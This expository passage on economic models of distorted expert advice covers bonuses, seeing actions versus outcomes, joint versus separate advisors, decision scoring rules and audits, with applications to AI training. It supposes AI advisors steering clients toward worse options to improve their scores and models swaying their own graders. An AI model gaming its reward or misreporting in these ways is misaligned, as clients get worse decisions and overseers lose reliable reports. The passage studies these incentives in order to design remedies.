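An advisor who is careful only about results that people will check is responding to how they evaluate her. Her evaluators can change their methods, but each remedy addresses only some causes of distorted advice.

### Bonuses for success and smaller penalties for failure

A bonus for successful risky advice offsets the fear of a visible failure. In the earlier example, an advisor needed to be 75% confident before she recommended a risk, and a bonus of 0.10 lowered that threshold to 50%. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that each rate of risky recommendations corresponds to exactly one bonus. In principle, an employer can therefore set the bonus to get the rate he wants, but he has to know how much reputation the advisor stands to gain or lose and how strong her evidence usually is.

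If the bonus is too large, the advisor will recommend projects that lose money on average. A bonus of 0.30 lowers her cutoff to 30%, so she recommends projects with a 40% chance of success. If each project earns or loses 10 million, those projects lose the company 2 million on average. A bonus that depends only on success also ignores the size of the loss when a project fails. If a failure cost 30 million instead, the company would need a 75% chance of success to break even, but an advisor with a bonus of 0.10 would still recommend projects with a 50% chance.

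The right bonus also varies between advisors. In the earlier comparison, the advisor with a reputation of 0.90 needed more confidence than the one at 0.50. But she would need a smaller bonus to bring her cutoff down to 50% (0.13 compared with 0.19), because she has less to gain or lose in total. Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest larger bonuses for junior advisors, to encourage them to explore.

An employer can reduce the penalty by promising not to dismiss an advisor over one failure. But he can't easily promise to think as well of her as before, and he can't make that promise for her future employers.

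Paying forecasters a bonus for each correct call doesn't help. The expected answer is the most likely to be right, so the bonus makes it even more attractive.

This remedy is simpler for AI systems than for people because the developer sets the score directly. If the penalty for a failed recommendation exceeds the client's loss, the developer can reduce the penalty. Changing the score is not enough for a model that stopped recommending risky options after early bad luck, because it also needs new evidence about those options.

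### What the evaluator sees

Giving evaluators more information about an advisor can make her advice worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing an expert's action and seeing its consequences. When evaluators can see the action, this can encourage experts to ignore useful evidence and do what people expect an able expert to do.

Suppose a manager has to choose between an established supplier and a new one. Only one will deliver on time, and it is equally likely to be either. Half of all managers are able. The table shows how often a manager's evidence points to the right supplier.

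| Right supplier | Able managers | Other managers |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 100% | 50% |
| New | 70% | 60% |

If managers follow their evidence, able ones choose the established supplier 65% of the time and the others 45%. Suppose one manager's evidence points to the new supplier, which then has a 72% chance of being the right choice. If her employer sees only whether the deliveries arrive on time, her reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.61 if they do and falls to 0.25 if they don't. She therefore picks the new supplier, as the company would want.

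If he also sees which supplier she picked, and assumes that she followed her evidence, her expected reputation is 0.39 if she picks the new supplier and 0.49 if she picks the established one. A wrong choice would prove that she isn't able if she picked the new supplier, but would lower her reputation only slightly if she picked the established one. So she picks the established supplier, even though it has only a 28% chance of delivering on time.

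If every manager makes the same choice, the employer learns nothing about their ability. Prat points out that such conformity makes the decision more likely to be wrong and the expert's ability harder to judge.

Whether seeing experts' actions is harmful depends on the kind of evidence they receive. Prat also found that information about actions and information about consequences can complement each other. Suppose the market thinks there is a 70% chance that project A is the right one and a 30% chance that it is B. Half of all managers have evidence that is always right, and the other half have worthless evidence. A manager whose evidence points to B thinks there is a 56% chance that B is right. If her employer sees only her choice, choosing A gives her a reputation of 0.58 and choosing B gives her 0.38, so she picks A. If the employer will also see whether the project works, she does better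 to pick B.

Showing evaluators an advisor's results therefore tends to be safer than showing them the advisor's choices. Nunnari, one of the researchers behind the coloured-ball experiment, similarly advised in Todesco's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable* that evaluators should judge by accuracy after the event. But evaluators have to see a forecast to score it, so choices can be hidden only when results can be measured separately, as with a fund's returns.

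The distinction also applies to AI systems. A program that computes a model's reward from profit alone won't favour an action for looking conventional, whereas a human rater who reads the recommendation might. But the program also can't penalise the model for making the profit in a harmful way.

### Consulting advisors separately or together

A company with two advisors can ask for separate reports or let them compare evidence and report jointly. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2019) found that the better choice depends on how uncertain the state of the world is.

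Suppose a product has an 80% prior chance of success. If the company separately asks the consultants whose tests are right either 80% or 60% of the time, each says that the product will sell, whatever her test showed. Adding more consultants doesn't help, because they all say the same thing. But if two of them compare notes and find that both tests predicted failure, the chance of success drops to 42%. Failure is now more likely than success, so a warning protects their reputations slightly better than an endorsement. If a success earns 10 million and a failure loses 20 million, these joint warnings raise the company's average earnings per product from 4 million to 5.2 million.

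Comparing notes does harm when the prior is weaker, such as 60%. If the company asked the two consultants separately, both would report honestly, and the company would launch only after two good tests, earning 2.2 million on average. If they confer and find that their tests conflict, the tests cancel out and success is still more likely than failure, so they hide the disagreement and give the same report as after two good tests. The company launches in both cases, and its average earnings fall to 1.4 million.

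In this model, a joint report can take only two forms, however many advisors contribute. This limit matters most to a client with a good safe alternative, who needs to know how likely success is, while other clients need to know only which result is more likely. Joint reports become more useful as the group grows, because a very large group could work out the true state almost for certain. If the advisors are equally well regarded, having them speak publicly in turn is never better than asking them separately.

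These results assume that advisors care about their own reputations and not about outperforming one another, so they have no reason to mislead colleagues. Advisors who compete with one another might share their evidence less freely.

According to Catonini and colleagues, Catonini and Stepanov (2019) showed that a client can also get better advice by committing to ask only in certain circumstances. For example, a company might consult an advisor only when its own test, which is right 70% of the time, comes out bad. The request then lowers the advisor's estimate from 80% to 63%, leaving her uncertain enough to report honestly. The company has to resist asking when its test comes out good, or she would learn nothing from the request.

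Sharing evidence could also help AI models trained to make the right call, because two bad test results together can change what the right call is. It would help less with copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. More simply, developers could ask each model for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule.

#### When a second opinion hides the result

*When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) presents a model in which a client may get a second opinion after a reform has started, and this can make the first expert's advice worse. Able experts always know whether a reform will work, less able ones are right more than half the time, and each expert knows which kind they are. If the client keeps the status quo, nobody learns what the reform would have done.

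Suppose half of experts are able, the others are right 60% of the time, and the reform is equally likely to succeed or fail. Less able experts fear a visible failure, so they recommend the reform only 67% of the time when their evidence favours it. Now suppose the client also gets a second opinion and cancels the reform if that opinion is unfavourable. The second opinion is unfavourable for every reform that would fail and for one in five that would succeed. Less able experts then recommend the reform 88% of the time when their evidence favours it, because a cancelled reform can't prove them wrong.

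If the reform gains or loses 10 million and costs another 5 million to start, allowing a second opinion lowers the client's average gain from 0.75 million to 0.71 million. Once the reform has begun, the client is right to act on the second opinion, but it would have done better to rule one out in advance. Liu and Sanyal suggest that the client could also hand the decision to someone with different preferences.

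### Letting the client choose between advisors

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a judge can remove the incentive to make moderate claims by favouring the more extreme of two plausible ones. Their formulas show how strong this preference has to be.

Suppose sales could be anywhere from 0 to 200,000 units with equal probability, and the judge's own estimate is always within 50,000 of the truth. She rules out any claim more than 50,000 from her estimate. A quack who claims 100,000 will sound plausible half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for one who claims 200,000. If the judge chose at random between plausible claims, every quack would say 100,000.

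To prevent this, the judge has to pick a plausible claim of 200,000 about 83% of the time and a plausible claim of 100,000 about 42% of the time. Either claim then gives the quack about a 21% chance of winning. The expert tells the truth, and the judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other rule would let her do better, and neither would a longer debate between the speakers.

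Some quacks still make cautious claims. If a quack speaks first and the judge already thinks he is 80% likely to be the expert, the quack will claim only figures between 75,000 and 125,000. Quacks may also avoid extreme claims when extreme results are rare. In both cases the real expert stays honest, but a quack's wrong claims look more like what the judge expected.

This remedy works through advisors' desire to look competent. It could work for people competing for a client or chatbots in a side-by-side test, but only if the judge picks a winner. If a developer instead rewarded each chatbot according to how likely the judge thought it was to be informed, two plausible answers would get the same reward, and chatbots would again do better by making moderate guesses.

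The model also assumes that one speaker is better informed than the other. In preference training, both answers often come from the same language model, so both may be informed or both may be guesses.

### Keeping a longer record

Klein and Mylovanov found that patience and a long horizon give an advisor reasons to be honest. The launch example suggests why a longer record might help. When four in five products sell, about 38% of all tests are bad, so an honest consultant would give about 19 warnings over 50 launches. One endorsement doesn't show whether she is hiding a bad test, but if she has given no warnings in 50 launches, she has almost certainly hidden bad tests.

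The evaluator has to look at more than how often a consultant was right. A consultant who endorses everything is right 80% of the time, which matches an honest consultant with the better tests and beats an honest one with the weaker tests, who is right 60% of the time. An evaluator who only counts correct calls will therefore encourage herding, however long the record is.

The evaluator can learn more by comparing outcomes after warnings with outcomes after endorsements. Half of the products that the honest consultant with the better tests warns against fail, compared with 6% of those she endorses. For the consultant who endorses everything, 20% of products fail and there are no warnings to compare. The evaluator can make this comparison only if he also sees how the products that drew warnings would have done.

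A long career can also bring new distortions. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest that unknown experts may take risks to build a record and then become cautious once they have one to protect. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2019) studies an adviser whose preferences differ from the client's. As the adviser's reputation for competence improves, the risk of being fired for incompetence falls, so pushing a private agenda becomes more attractive. As a result, clients sometimes fire even very competent advisers. Patience also makes the problem worse for the honest mechanic in Ely and Välimäki's model.

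Developers can test an AI model on thousands of past questions whose answers it hasn't seen, which gives it a long track record much faster than a person could build one. This helps them choose between models, but it doesn't by itself change any model's advice.

### Scoring advice that decides what happens

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty when the advice doesn't affect which outcome gets scored. But when the advice determines the client's choice, the same rule can reward an advisor for steering the client toward a worse option.

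Suppose a company will launch one of two products. A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance, and an AI advisor estimates both correctly. The company launches whichever product has the higher forecast, then gives that forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. If the advisor reports both estimates honestly, the company launches A and the advisor's expected score is 0.25. If it reports only a 20% chance for A but is honest about B, the company launches B and the expected score is 0.19. The advisor scores better by promoting the worse product because B's outcome is easier to predict.

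The example comes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), and Hudson (2024) retells it with a logarithmic score in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Othman and Sandholm proved that if a client always takes the action that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single advisor will reveal which action the client would prefer.

This distortion can arise even when advisors do not care about looking competent. It favours whichever option has the more predictable result, so it can look like conservative advice when that option is also the safe one.

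Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that paying experts for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company builds wind, never tests her correction and pays her nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company builds solar, and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

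#### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that such a market gives experts a strict incentive to be honest only if the company takes every action with some probability. Suppose two experts disagree only about wind. If there is no chance that the company will build wind, both expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. With a single expert, a score can create a strict incentive without meeting this condition, but only in rare cases.

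Once every action has some chance of being chosen, the company can remove the model's incentive to steer the decision by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the company launches the product with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the one with the lower forecast 1% of the time, a score for the lower-forecast product counts about 100 times as much, which offsets how rarely the company launches it. The model's expected total is therefore the sum of its scores for A and B, whichever it promotes. In the example, honesty gives a total of 0.44, and the false forecast for A raises it to 0.53.

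Once in every 100 decisions, the company has to launch a product that it believes is worse. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a bad enough action at random, and that training a model this way requires more data when those actions are rarer. The method suits low-stakes, repeated choices, such as which advertisement to show, or training in a simulator, but it is much harder to justify for surgery.

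Random choices also help counter the hot stove effect, because they produce results for options that a learner might otherwise have stopped trying. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated learning agents that hold different information and receive scores of this kind.

#### Ways to avoid random choices

Chen and colleagues instead propose asking one expert for a recommendation and paying her a share of the profit. She then wants the company to choose the most profitable option, and it can always follow her advice. If she shares losses as well as gains, this also avoids the gambling that a bonus for success can encourage.

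This method works for any client who wants the highest expected profit, but not for one who would rather toss a coin between two options than choose either. It assumes the expert isn't risk-averse, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to divide the reward among several experts. An AI developer could use the same method by training a model on the client's profit, but many clients want things that are hard to measure.

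Hudson instead makes two advisors compete. Each receives her own accuracy score minus her rival's. Suppose both know the true chances for products A and B, and the client believes the more favourable forecast for each product. If one advisor says that A has only a 20% chance, her rival's honest forecast of 50% still leads the client to choose A, and her Brier score is on average 0.09 worse than her rival's. If both are honest, they tie whichever product the client chooses, so neither gains by steering the client toward either one.

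In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on this competitive score improved both the models' accuracy and the client's results. It also reduced steering that a model had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than removing the reward for steering did.

The main proofs assume that both advisors know the true probabilities. If one advisor knew more about A than her rival did, she could expect to win by more when the client chose A, so she might steer the client toward it. The method could apply to people as well as AI systems, but an AI developer can more easily have two advisors answer the same questions.

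### Judging the reasoning before the result

An evaluator can also judge advice before anyone knows the result, by asking whether it followed from the evidence, so that luck doesn't affect the judgment. Three in ten projects with a 70% chance of success will fail, and an advisor who recommended one of these for good reasons would not be rated lower for it. The evaluator can review a warning in the same way as an endorsement, even if the client cancels the project and nobody learns how it would have done.

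An evaluator who knows only what the consultant reported may reward her for confirming what he already believes. When four in five products sell, a bad test is a mild sign of low ability, so he will lower her reputation to 0.42 if she reports a bad test and raise it to 0.55 if she reports a good one, and so she will report a good test whatever she found.

He can avoid some of this by inspecting the evidence itself, such as the survey's sample, questions and raw answers. A well-run survey with an unwelcome result could then count in the consultant's favour. But he may still find familiar methods more convincing, and she can leave out evidence he doesn't know about.

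AI systems face the same pressure when people or other models grade their explanations. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) adds that a persuasive report can influence its own grade. The paper proposes letting advice influence the client's decision but basing the advisor's pay on something her report can't affect, such as a hidden test, a later audit or other advisors' reports.

Della Penna also calculates how much influence an advisor can have over her own grade before honesty stops being her best strategy. Suppose payments range from 0 to 1, and an honest report would earn her 0.05 more on average than the best dishonest one if her report didn't affect her grade. Honesty is then guaranteed only if her report can change the probability of any grade by less than 2.5 percentage points. In the worst case, half of the damage to her incentive to be honest comes from manipulating the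 grade and half from pandering to a biased evaluator.

Paying advisors more doesn't solve this problem, because it raises the reward for influencing the evaluator as much as the reward for honesty. Higher pay can help if the advisor has a fixed private interest in the client's decision, since a large enough payment for honesty will outweigh that interest.

Random audits reduce the advisor's influence on her own payment in proportion to how often they happen. If an independent verdict replaces the usual one in half of all cases, her report affects her payment half as much. For a human consultant, the auditor could be a second analyst who works from the raw data without reading her report. For an AI model, it could be a separate program that checks the result without reading the model's explanation.
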